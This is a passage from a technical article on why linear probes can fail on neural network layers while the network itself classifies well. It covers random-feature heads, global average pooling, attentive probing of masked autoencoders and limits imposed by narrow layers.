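Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used nearly the same model to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. They showed that averaging d such features is over 99% accurate if their means are at least 3/√d from zero. With 1,024 features, the required mean is 0.094, and a single feature with that mean is right only 54% of the time. Moving every feature by twice its mean in the wrong direction makes the classifier almost always wrong. On MNIST, they found that an ordinary linear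 classifier also gave weight to weakly predictive pixels, though they note that some of these weights could come from noise in the training data.

### Random features with a trained head

In a random-features model, the hidden layers keep their random starting weights, and training adjusts only the head. With one hidden layer of m units, the model computes

f(x) = β₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + β_mφ(w_m·x + b_m)

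where φ is the nonlinear function. The weights w and constants b stay random, and training sets only the β. This is the same as training a linear probe on an untrained network. It is an extreme case of what researchers call the lazy regime, which *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) defines as learning without changing internal features. In the rich regime, the network learns features that suit the task.

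Random layers can help because they are nonlinear. The two classes in XOR have equal means, but a ReLU unit with random weights almost always gives them different means if it is active for some of the four points and inactive for others. With enough such units, the classes become linearly separable.

Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to the layers of their small MNIST network before they trained it. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A linear head trained on those layers would therefore have classified about 98% of the digits correctly, although the hidden layers had learned nothing. But this isn't an example of an accurate network with near-chance probes, because linear probes did well throughout the network.

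Random features do much worse on harder images. Chu (2026), in *From Dataset Spectral Geometry to Network Weights*, trained networks with one fully connected hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Hidden units | Only the head trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,428 | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,110 | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,136 | 35.4% | 51.4% |

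The MNIST score is below the roughly 92% that a linear classifier gets from raw pixels. Training lasted only 20 epochs, so the head may not have finished fitting. Chu also built fixed hidden units from the main directions in which each class's training images vary. A head trained on those units reached 97.2%, 86.5% and 44.8% on the three datasets. A trained head can therefore do well without further training of the hidden layer, but only if the fixed features suit the data.

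The way we fit the readout can also make random features look worse than they are. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares a pretrained image model, DINOv3, with an untrained copy. With a fixed penalty on large weights, a linear readout of the untrained copy explained 33% of the variance in its target. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised this to 66%, while the pretrained model scored about 90% either way. The features of the untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the readout needed larger weights, which the fixed penalty discouraged.

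A probe sometimes does as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed six models of brain-wave recordings and untrained copies of them. On sleep stages and emotions, the untrained copies matched or beat half of the pretrained models. The pretrained models had learned from other tasks, so the result doesn't show that networks trained directly on the labels would do no better than random ones. But it is another reason to run the same probe on an untrained copy.

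### Freezing the head or the hidden layers

We can also test the head's importance by fixing its weights and training the rest of the network. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) replaced the head's weights with a fixed matrix that gives each class a random direction perpendicular to all the others. They scaled each input to the head to length 1, and the only parts of the head they trained were one overall scale and a constant for each class.

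| Network and data | Trained head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

In these image classifiers, the hidden layers could do nearly all the learning. Fixing the final layer worked less well for a language model that chose among about 33,000 words. Fixed random directions gave poor results, and even fixed directions from pretrained word vectors raised the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 74.1 to 81.2. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that related words need related directions.

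These results show that good classification doesn't depend on training the head, but they don't rule out weak cues, because a fixed head still adds up all its inputs. Suppose the head's weights in the 1,024-unit example are fixed at random values of +1 and −1. The hidden layers then only need to give each cue the sign that matches its weight for the network to be 94.5% accurate again, with units that are right 52% of the time.

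Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, compared training the head with training other parts of the network. They left everything else at its random starting values, apart from the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, which they always trained. After 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Trained part, besides normalisation | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
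|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 60.9% |
| Head | 37.0% | 68.6% |
| First block | 61.2% | 73.0% |
| Second block | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| Third block | 74.3% | 76.3% |

A trained block with a random head did better than a trained head on random blocks. The comparison is uneven because the Wide ResNet's head has about 2,600 weights and its second block has over a million. On CIFAR-100, where the head is larger, training the DenseNet's head worked better than training any single block.

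In longer runs, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos trained only the head and 10% of the filters in each layer. The Wide ResNet reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.2% for full training. When they set the other 90% of the filters to zero instead of leaving them random, accuracy fell to 91.5%. The random filters therefore added 2.6 points, and the trained 10% accounted for most of the accuracy.

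Random filters are more useful if the network learns to recombine them before the head. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze every filter wider than one pixel and trained the rest. Networks in which a 1×1 convolution follows these filters lost only 1.6–1.9 points on CIFAR-10, while the others lost at least 16. A 1×1 convolution takes weighted sums of the channels at each position. If it directly follows random filters F₁ to F_n, a sum with weights v₁ to v_n gives

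v₁(F₁∗x) + … + v_n(F_n∗x) = (v₁F₁ + … + v_nF_n)∗x

where ∗ stands for convolution. This is the output of a new, learned filter, so a network with frozen random filters can still learn useful features in its hidden layers. In practice, normalisation and nonlinear functions often come between the two steps, so the equation holds only approximately.

Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, reports that game-playing agents reached expert play in Pong when only the layers after a random encoder were trained, but they learned slowly. They needed at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent whose encoder was also trained. The random encoder's outputs were far from zero relative to how much they varied, and many units in the next layer stopped responding. Subtracting the average screen from every input let the Pong agents learn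 about as fast as agents with a trained encoder did on unaltered screens, but in Breakout a large gap remained. Poor scaling can therefore make random features look less useful than they are, but it doesn't account for everything that training the encoder adds.

Normally trained networks differ in how much they rely on the final linear head. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) propose a measure from 0 to 1 that compares the activations before and after the head. At 0, the head's input varies only in the directions that affect the outputs, so the hidden layers have left no irrelevant variation for the head to remove. Higher values mean that more irrelevant variation remains.

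On CIFAR-10, the measure was 0.026 for a ResNet-18 and 0.48 for a fully connected network. In the weak-cue example with independent noise it would be about 0.89, because the useful direction has a variance of 3.56 and each of the other 1,023 directions has a variance of 1:

1 − 3.56/√(3.56² + 1,023) ≈ 0.89

The ResNet-18 is therefore very different from the weak-cue example, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee such a difference. Nam and colleagues made training lazier by shrinking the target outputs, which raised the measure from 0.049 to 0.56. The networks still fitted all their training data, and test accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 88.3%.

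### What a linear head cannot do

A linear head can only take weighted sums of its inputs. If those inputs were the two XOR bits, the head would stay at chance after training, as a linear probe would.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found a similar failure on addition modulo 199. They gave a two-layer transformer random weights and trained only its linear output layer. It learned 47.9% of the training pairs but got only 0.4% of new pairs right, when guessing would give 0.5%. When they also trained the vectors that represent the input numbers, accuracy rose to 100% on both. The random middle layers could therefore produce a linearly readable answer from trained input vectors, but training the head alone couldn't make up for random ones. Training only the head worked much better for checking whether parentheses balance, where accuracy reached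 92.3%.

Random features also have theoretical limits. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) considers imitating a single ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs. Ordinary gradient training of one hidden unit can learn this task, but for a head on random features, either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

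Training a few hidden units can help a great deal. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error of networks in which only some hidden units are trainable. In one example with five inputs and badly matched random weights, a random unit counts for only about 1/68 as much as a trained one. Training 4.1% of the units gives 90% of the reduction in the bound that training all of them would. But the bound is then still about 160 times as high as with full training, so the error may still be large.

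A strong head can explain weak probe scores on parts of its input, such as single units, one position or a small random sample of units. The head alone can't explain why a linear probe fails on a whole earlier layer. A nonlinear step after that layer must also make the class linearly readable, as the last hidden layer of BlueDot's puzzle network does for "country". If a well-trained linear probe failed on the head's whole input, the head would fail too.

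## What global average pooling removes before the probe sees it

Researchers often apply global average pooling at every layer they probe, while the network usually applies it only once, just before the final head. If the class depends on where the activations are, a probe on the pooled activations can fail even though the rest of the network receives the full feature map.

### A pooled probe uses the same weights at every position

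Suppose a layer has C channels and P positions, and h_cp is the activation of channel c at position p. A linear probe on the pooled vector gives class k the score

Σ_c W_kc · (1/P) Σ_p h_cp + b_k = Σ_c Σ_p (W_kc/P) · h_cp + b_k

A pooled probe is equivalent to a flattened probe with the same weights at every position. Karjauv (2026) writes this identity in another form in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*. Applying the classifier at every position and averaging the scores gives exactly the scores of the pooled vector.

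We can also write down what pooling takes away. For one channel, let w_p be a flattened probe's weights, w̄ their mean, and h̄ the pooled activation. Then

Σ_p w_p h_p = P·w̄·h̄ + Σ_p (w_p − w̄)(h_p − h̄)

A pooled probe can reproduce the first term but not the second, which depends on how the activations vary from place to place.

If the network itself pools before a linear head, a probe on the pooled features can still match the network's accuracy. Pooling can even improve the probe's accuracy on new images, because a probe with fewer weights is less likely to overfit. With 64 channels on an 8×8 grid and ten classes, a probe on the flattened features has 40,960 weights, while one on the pooled features has 640.

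At earlier layers, the network still has convolutions to apply before it pools. A convolution alone doesn't recover anything that pooling would remove. Apart from effects at the border, the average of its output is the sum of the filter's weights times the average of its input. A ReLU after the convolution changes this. Take two rows of eight activations, each wrapping round at the end:

- 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0
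- 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0

The rows 11001100 and 10101010 both average ½, so a linear probe can't tell them apart after global average pooling. A filter that subtracts each value's right-hand neighbour, followed by a ReLU, outputs 1 wherever a row drops from 1 to 0. That happens twice in the first row and four times in the second, so the pooled values after this layer are ¼ and ½, which a linear probe can separate.

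Pooling causes the probe to fail here only if the stripes always start at the same place. If they start at a random point, each position equals 1 in half the examples of both classes. The class means are therefore the same on the flattened map too, and a logistic probe stays at chance even without pooling.

### A bar on the left or right

Suppose a layer has one channel on an 8×8 grid, and the activations are 1 along a vertical bar and 0 elsewhere. In class 0 the bar fills the second column, and in class 1 it fills the seventh. A linear probe on the flattened activations, with weights of −1 on the left half and +1 on the right, gives scores of −8 and +8, so it is always correct. But global average pooling gives 8/64 = 0.125 for both classes, so no probe on the pooled value, linear or nonlinear, can beat chance.

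The 1,024 weak cues from the previous section, which filled 16 channels on an 8×8 grid, show a partial loss. There, all the means of ±0.05 had the same sign, and with independent noise a linear head reached 94.5%. Now suppose that in each channel only a fraction q of the positions rise in class 1, while the others fall by the same amount. A flattened probe can adjust the sign of each weight and still reach 94.5%. The pooled channel has a mean of ±0.05·(2q − 1) and a standard deviation of 1/8, so the best probe on all 16 channels has an accuracy of

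Φ(1.6·|2q − 1|)

| Positions per channel that rise in class 1 | Flattened map | Pooled vector |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 64 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 56 of 64 | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| 48 of 64 | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| 40 of 64 | 94.5% | 65.5% |
| 32 of 64 | 94.5% | 50.0% |

If we choose each sign at random, the pooled probe typically gets about 58% accuracy, no more than a probe on a single position of the map.

When all the signs agree, pooling makes the cues easier to learn. With only 100 training examples, accuracy on new examples rises from the earlier 76% to 94%, because the probe estimates 16 weights instead of 1,024.

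### How position can survive pooling

A pooled vector can still contain position information. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small CIFAR-10 images in one cell of a grid on a black canvas and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell. The last convolution had one channel per cell, and the averages of these channels served directly as the class scores. The network always named the correct cell.

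They also trained a version that shuffled the pooled channels at random before a linear layer:

| Grid | Chance | Ordinary pooling | Shuffled channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 11.1% | 100% | 78.8% |
| 5×5 | 4.0% | 100% | 37.8% |
| 7×7 | 2.0% | 100% | 21.4% |

The channel order must have varied during training, since the linear layer could have learned to undo a fixed shuffle. Islam and colleagues conclude that the order of the channels encodes position, meaning that different channels respond to different places and a classifier needs a consistent order to tell them apart. The shuffled networks still did about ten times better than chance on the largest grid. Shuffling leaves the sum of the channels unchanged, so those networks may have learned to encode some of the position in that sum.

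The same two designs did much better at recognising the object in the image, scoring 82.1% with ordinary pooling and 69.9% with shuffled channels on the 7×7 grid. Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that information about the object depends little on channel order. But the second network was trained with shuffling and could adapt to it. Shuffling the channels of a normally trained classifier just before its head would make the head apply its weights to the wrong channels.

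A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so it may seem odd that its channels can tell places apart. The borders make this possible. Networks usually surround each map with zeros, called padding, so that filters can also be applied at the edge. A small network for the bar task can use the padding in three steps:

1. One channel starts with the value 1 everywhere, which a constant in the layer can provide.
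2. Each of the next four layers copies this channel one column to the right. The first column receives a zero from the padding each time, so after four layers the left half is 0 and the right half is 1. Call this map m. Another channel carries the bar, x, along unchanged.
3. The next layer computes ReLU(x + m − 1), which is 1 only where there is a bar in the right half.

The average of the new channel is 0.125 for a bar on the right and 0 for a bar on the left, so a linear head after pooling can classify every image. In every layer before step 3, the last nonlinear step, the averages of x and m are the same for both classes, so pooled probes stay at chance, while probes on the flattened maps are perfectly accurate.

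As well as having a map of positions, the network in this example must combine position with content nonlinearly before it pools. If it only added m to x, the pooled value would be the same for both classes.

Padding that mirrors or repeats the edge values can also provide position information, and Islam and colleagues got 100% accuracy with it too. Like zero padding, it treats the border differently from the interior, and ResNet-18's filters cover a large part of the image by the last layer. If the padding wrapped round to the opposite side and the network did no downsampling, moving the bar would only shift every feature map. The pooled vector would be identical for both classes, so the network itself would stay at chance.

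### When training produces position channels

The loss gives a channel a reason to encode position only if position helps to predict the label. For a network that pools and then applies a linear head with weights V, the gradient at the last feature map is

∂loss/∂h_cp = (1/P) Σ_k V_kc (p_k − y_k)

where p_k − y_k is the error in the predicted probability of class k. The right-hand side is the same at every position. Training therefore pushes a channel's values up or down by the same amount across the map, without favouring one place over another. In Islam and colleagues' task, the label was the position, so the earlier layers had to learn channels that respond in particular cells. The same applies to the bar.

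Position information can also remain after pooling as a by-product of learning to classify. Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary ImageNet classes and trained only a 1×1 convolution followed by pooling, which amounts to a linear probe on the pooled features. The probe could recover the location of the small images, and as before, shuffling the channels made it fail.

Some networks use these channels. Islam and colleagues took a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and ranked its 2,048 pooled channels by how much they changed when the image was mirrored. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 74.0% to 64.7%, while setting 500 random channels to zero lowered it to 70.5%. Mirroring an image also changes the response of any lopsided filter, so they repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and found a similar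 pattern.

Position matters for that task, but much less for naming an object. On CIFAR-100, Islam and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the pooled vectors of two crops of the same image. The share of predictions that did not change after a small shift rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, while accuracy stayed at 72.6%.

A middle layer does not need to convert positional information into channel information as long as later layers receive the full map, because they can do the conversion. Success with a pooled probe on the last layer is therefore weak evidence that pooling is harmless at earlier layers.

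### When averaging dilutes a local cue

Pooling can also hide a cue that is strong in one place and absent elsewhere. Suppose one cell of a 7×7 grid has a score of 10 for the correct class and 0 for a rival class, while each of the other 48 cells has 0 for the correct class and 0.5 for the rival. The correct class averages 0.20 and the rival averages 0.49, so the rival wins.

Karjauv looked for such cases in five pretrained networks by applying each network's own head to every cell of its last feature map. He tested them on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers misclassify.

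| Network | Correct class first | Correct class in top five | Correct class first in at least one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 3.8% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2% | 24.8% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9% | 43.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin | 18.0% | 42.9% | 51.1% |
| MaxViT | 23.3% | 49.2% | 56.9% |

Karjauv concludes that many of the errors arise when the network averages over positions. But finding the correct class somewhere on the grid is a lenient test, because every different prediction across the cells counts as a guess. If the predictions at 49 cells were random and independent, with 1,000 equally likely classes, the correct class would appear in about 5% of images. Real predictions tend to be plausible classes, so the true baseline is probably higher. Counting the pooled classifier's top five predictions raises ResNet-50's score from 7.2% to 24.8%, which is more than half of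 the gain.

A network can also pass the test using the background alone. When Karjauv covered the object in ordinary ImageNet images, ResNet-50 still predicted the object's class in at least one background cell in 28.7% of cases. A fairer test would also count how often the network predicts a plausible but absent class somewhere on the grid.

Averaging also helps, as it does with the weak cues, because single cells are unreliable. On ordinary ImageNet images, only 33.7% of the cells that overlapped the object gave the correct class in ResNet-50, but the pooled prediction was correct for 80.3% of images. The ImageNet-A errors are not examples of an accurate network with a weak probe, because the network itself pools and gets those images wrong.

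In another experiment, Karjauv drew three to five shapes per image from 20 classes and labelled each image with the class of one shape, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 trained on these labels had a pooled accuracy of about 26%. No classifier or probe could do better, because nothing in the image shows which shape provided the label. Yet in 94% of the cells that overlapped a shape, the predicted class was that of a shape in the image.

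Vision transformers spread information across the image before they pool. In Swin and MaxViT, at least one background cell predicted the object's class in about 90% of ordinary ImageNet images, but in only 36–38% after Karjauv covered the object. Much of the evidence in the background had therefore come from the object. Location information can survive this mixing. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* that vision transformers preserve spatial information, though the way the network classifies noticeably affects this.

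### Choosing a pooling size

A probe can use averages over blocks of each map, as a compromise between the full map and a single average per channel. Dividing each map into a 4×4 grid of blocks gives 16 numbers per channel. For a layer with 64 channels on a 56×56 grid, the flattened map has 200,704 values, the 4×4 version has 1,024, and the fully pooled vector has 64.

In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) trained probes on reduced feature maps from two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on 32×32 images and the other on 224×224. They shrank each layer's maps to between one and seven values per side, either by averaging blocks or by keeping single values. Stronger reduction lowered the probe scores, especially in early layers. With averaging, the curve of accuracy against depth kept roughly the same shape, but this pattern disappeared when they kept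 only a single value per channel.

They chose averages on a 4×4 grid because the curves differed little from those for larger grids and the probes were still small enough to train. They had worried in advance that full pooling would disadvantage early layers. An early filter covers only a small part of the image, so its outputs vary more from place to place, and averaging them all mixes unrelated content.

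Averaging an 8×8 map over 2×2 blocks to get a 4×4 grid is a compromise, and whether it works depends on the size of the pattern. If the weak cues have balanced signs, with all the positive positions in the left half and all the negative ones in the right, the probe keeps its full 94.5% accuracy. If the signs alternate like a chessboard, the two positive and two negative positions in each block cancel, and the probe is at 50% again.

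The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because a 4×4 grid gives the probe 16 times as many inputs as full pooling. On a layer with few channels, the extra inputs alone could improve the probe's accuracy.

For more direct evidence, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, trained a separate probe at every position of every layer in a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10. In early layers, probes near the centre did best and those in the corners did worst. The differences shrank in later layers, where the filters covered more of the image. In the last layer, a probe at any one position did about as well as a probe on the pooled vector, because each position already held a summary of the whole image and averaging had little left to remove.

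In their 2016 experiments on ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio pooled every layer fully, and their probe after the first block had an error of 0.94. Some of that error may come from pooling, which probably raised the error more for early blocks than for late ones. Linear readability may therefore rise less steeply with depth than their table suggests.

### The dispute over masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders show how hard it can be to separate the effects of aggregation from those of nonlinear encoding. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues trained vision transformers without class labels. They hid 75% of each image's patches, gave an encoder the rest, and trained a small decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels. They then discarded the decoder and tested the encoder on ImageNet classes. Because the encoder had never learned to classify, a linear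 probe on its output was not guaranteed to do well.

A linear probe on a masked autoencoder with a large, 24-block encoder reached 73.5% accuracy. Training the last block along with the classifier raised accuracy to 81.0%, and training all the blocks raised it to 84.9%. MoCo v3, which learns by comparing different views of images, had a higher linear-probe score (77.6%) but did worse than the masked autoencoder when one or more blocks were also trained. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that masked autoencoders learn strong nonlinear features.

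Besides applying a nonlinear function, a transformer block moves information between patches. Its first half, attention, does this, and its second half, a small fully connected network, processes each patch separately. Training the whole block can therefore also improve how the network gathers information from different parts of the image.

Attentive probing tests this possibility with a frozen encoder. The probe learns a vector u, called a query, and uses it to weight the patches before summing them:

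a_p = exp(u·h_p) / Σ_q exp(u·h_q), pooled vector = Σ_p a_p h_p

Here h_p is the vector for patch p. If u = 0, all the weights are equal and the result is GAP. Otherwise, patches that match the query count for more. A linear classifier then uses the pooled vector. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many versions of this method and proposes one with several queries and few other weights. These are its ImageNet results, with fine-tuning figures from the original papers:

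| Pretraining | Encoder | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | Small | 47.4% | 64.6% | 80.6% |
| Masked autoencoder | Base | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Masked autoencoder | Large | 76.0% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| SimMIM, also masked | Base | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| DINO, compares views | Base | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |

Attention helped the masked methods far more than it helped DINO, whose training already produces one summary vector for the whole image. It also helped small encoders most. It closed about half of the gap between the linear probe and full fine-tuning for the small masked autoencoder, and about a third for the large one.

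Most of the gain for the base encoder comes from weighting the patches. A linear probe on the plain average scored 66.7%, and weighting the patches with a single learned query raised this to 71.8%. Adding a trained matrix to the plain average raised it only to 68.0%. An extra linear step doesn't let a linear probe represent anything new, so that small gain must come from easier training. With 12 queries and a matrix, accuracy was 75.1%. Probes with further nonlinear layers usually did only slightly better than simpler attentive probes and used many more weights.

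The paper also replaced individual attention maps with uniform weights. Accuracy fell more when the replaced map had concentrated on the object than when it had spread its weight widely. This fits the dilution account, in which a plain average mixes a few informative patches with many uninformative ones.

But attentive probing is itself nonlinear, because the weights a_p depend on the activations. And aggregation doesn't easily explain why accuracy still rose from 73.5% to 79.1% when He and colleagues trained only the fully connected half of the last block. Their classifier used the vector of one extra token that had collected information from the patches. The fully connected half transforms this vector without access to the others, so training it couldn't have changed which patches contributed. Unless the different training settings account for the gain, most of the improvement from 73.5%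 to 81.0% came from nonlinear processing of a vector that already summarized the patches.

The two sets of results are compatible. If average pooling mixes the object with its background, a nonlinear head may be able to discount the background afterwards, while an attentive probe leaves much of it out of the summary. Either would raise accuracy, and the gains would overlap. One could measure the overlap by training three probes on the same frozen encoder: a nonlinear probe on the plain average, an attentive probe, and one that combines the two.

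*Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (Eing, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on V-JEPA, a video model trained to predict the features of hidden regions. In that work, attentive pooling improved action recognition by about 17 points over average pooling. V-JEPA's developers suggested that this was because nothing in the model's training makes its features linearly separable. That may be true, but better weighting of the patches would also explain the gain.

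Position could be a third explanation. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) found that some of the strongest directions of variation in masked models track whether a patch is at the left or right, or top or bottom, of the image. DINO and a supervised transformer did not show this pattern. Suppressing these directions raised the masked autoencoder's accuracy from 59.3% to 60.6% in a test that classified images by comparing patches with their nearest neighbours.

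This can't explain much of a low linear-probe score, though. If each patch vector is the sum of a content part and a part that depends only on position, averaging over all patches turns the position part into the same constant for every image, and the probe's bias term can cancel it. Similarly, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues avoided trained heads in their tests because such heads can learn to compensate for the unwanted directions.

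An attentive probe may be able to use the position part. Without it, attentive pooling would fail on the bar just as plain averaging does, because rearranging the patch vectors leaves their weighted sum unchanged. If the patch vectors encode left and right, a query can give more weight to one side of the image, so the pooled vector differs between a bar on the left and one on the right.

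## How a small number of channels limits the network and the probe

A narrow layer can lower a linear probe's score in two ways. It gives the probe few numbers to work with, which would limit a probe on any layer reduced to the same size. It may also lead the network to encode the classes in a form that a linear probe can't read. Comparing a narrow network with a wide one doesn't separate these effects, because both can change with width. A low score isn't inevitable in either case, since even two numbers can represent many classes in a form that a linear probe can read.

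### How many splits a flat boundary can make

Suppose we pool a layer with 8 channels, so that every image becomes a point in eight dimensions, and give N of these points random labels, 0 or 1. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) derives the probability that a linear probe can fit all N labels by counting the labelings that such a probe can fit. The probability doesn't depend on where the points lie, as long as they are in general position, meaning that no nine of them lie on the same hyperplane.

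Let f(N, d) be the number of ways a flat boundary can split N points in d dimensions, and add one more point. If a boundary that makes one of the old splits can pass through the new point, a small nudge puts that point on either side, and the old split becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point costs one dimension of freedom, so f(N, d − 1) of the old splits double:

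f(N + 1, d) = f(N, d) + f(N, d − 1)

The solution is

f(N, d) = 2·[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

There are 2^N possible splits. The linearly separable share therefore equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 14 of 16 splits, and the missing two are XOR and its opposite. For 8 channels, it gives:

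| Points | Splits a linear probe can make |
|---|---|
| 9 | 100% |
| 12 | 96.7% |
| 18 | 50% |
| 27 | 3.8% |
| 36 | 0.09% |

A probe can make half of all possible splits when there are two points per adjustable number. A probe on 8 channels has 8 weights and a constant, so it reaches this halfway mark at 18 points. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives an approximation in which the share of possible splits drops more steeply with added points as the layer gets wider. With 10% more points than the halfway mark, a probe on 8 channels can still make about a third of the splits, but a probe on 1,000 channels can make only about one in 100,000.

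Unlike a random split, a real class can form a tight cluster. If a network gathers all its pictures of cats into one such cluster, 8 channels can be enough for any number of pictures, so the count is more useful when we apply it to clusters. Suppose a network has sorted its images into 100 tight clusters in general position, one per class, and we divide the classes into two random groups. A linear probe can separate 99.9% of such groupings with 64 channels, but only about 3 in 10¹⁹ with 8. A least-squares probe on those 8 channels would typically get about 62 of the 100 clusters right, although the network separates all 100. Real groupings, such as animals and vehicles, are easier if the network puts related classes near each other.

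Wide inputs can instead make a probe's training accuracy misleadingly high. A linear probe on a flattened map with 4,096 values can fit any labels on up to 4,097 images in general position, so its training accuracy can be perfect even when the layer contains nothing useful.

### Many classes in two numbers

A layer with two activations can hold any number of linearly readable classes. Place K classes at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and give each class a weight vector that points at its own position. The score of class k for a point at angle θ is then cos(θ − 2πk/K). The correct class scores 1 and its nearest rivals score cos(2π/K), so the gap is

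1 − cos(2π/K)

The gap shrinks roughly with the square of K. The table's last column shows the accuracy when each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Classes | Score gap | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 0.022 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 47% |

Having too few channels therefore reduces the margin for error before it makes the classes unreadable. The gaps between classes are just as small for the network's own head if the circle is its input. A linear classifier also needs larger weights as the classes get closer together. To give the correct class a 99% probability, the weight vectors need a length of about 28 with 10 classes and about 2,700 with 100.

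Some trained language models also arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists these circles as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a linear direction. Although the circles are nonlinear in the survey's sense, a linear probe could still classify the day or month perfectly from a clean circle, with score gaps of 0.38 for days and 0.13 for months.

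A network can also represent more features in a narrow layer than the layer has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it makes some feature directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well different decoders can undo the overlap. In its simplest case, a one-dimensional layer stores h = f₁ − f₂, where the features f₁ and f₂ are never negative and usually zero. ReLU(h) then recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except on the rare inputs where both are active. A linear decoder can explain only half the variance of each feature.

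That limit applies to recovering a feature's value, and a probe's task is usually easier. If each feature is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, the rule "f₁ is present if h > ½" fails only when both features are present, which happens on 0.25% of inputs. Its accuracy is 99.75%, compared with 95% for always answering "absent". Superposition is therefore a poor explanation for a near-chance probe when the features are few and sparse, but a better one when many are active together. Dai Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. A decoder that searches for a sparse solution can do so with a width that grows only linearly, apart from a logarithmic factor.

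### What a network two units wide cannot do

A narrow network cannot make some arrangements of classes linearly separable. In the earlier example of a disc and a surrounding ring, the two classes have the same mean, which keeps a logistic probe at chance. If every hidden layer has only two units, no number of layers can make these classes linearly separable. Christopher Olah gave the topological argument for this in 2014.

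A closed loop can be drawn within the ring so that it surrounds the disc. If a layer has an invertible weight matrix and a nonlinear function that always increases, such as tanh, it can bend and stretch the plane but can't tear it or move two points to the same place. The loop therefore still encloses the disc after the layer is applied. Any half-plane that contains the loop also contains everything inside it, so no line can separate the ring from the disc.

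If the weight matrix is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point. Every point of the disc then maps to the same place as some point of the loop, and no later layer can separate the two. ReLU is not invertible either, but we can approximate it as closely as we like with an invertible function that has a tiny slope below zero. If a ReLU network separated the disc from the ring, the same network with a close enough approximation in place of ReLU would separate them too, which we have just ruled out.

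A third ReLU unit makes the disc and the ring linearly separable. If the three units point in directions 120° apart, the sum of their outputs for a point at distance r from the centre lies between 0.87r and r. This sum is at most 1 in the disc and at least 1.73 in the ring, so a threshold of 1.4 separates them.

The argument rules out only perfect accuracy. If the network misclassifies a thin slice of the ring, the rest is C-shaped, and the topology doesn't prevent a deep network from moving the disc out through the gap. The argument also assumes that every hidden layer is two units wide. An 8-channel convolution on an 8×8 grid produces 512 activations, so the limit rarely applies directly to image classifiers.

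A small number of channels limits the network as much as the probe, so it can't by itself produce an accurate network whose layers give near-chance probe results. For that to happen, a later layer, such as a wider one, would have to separate the classes.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

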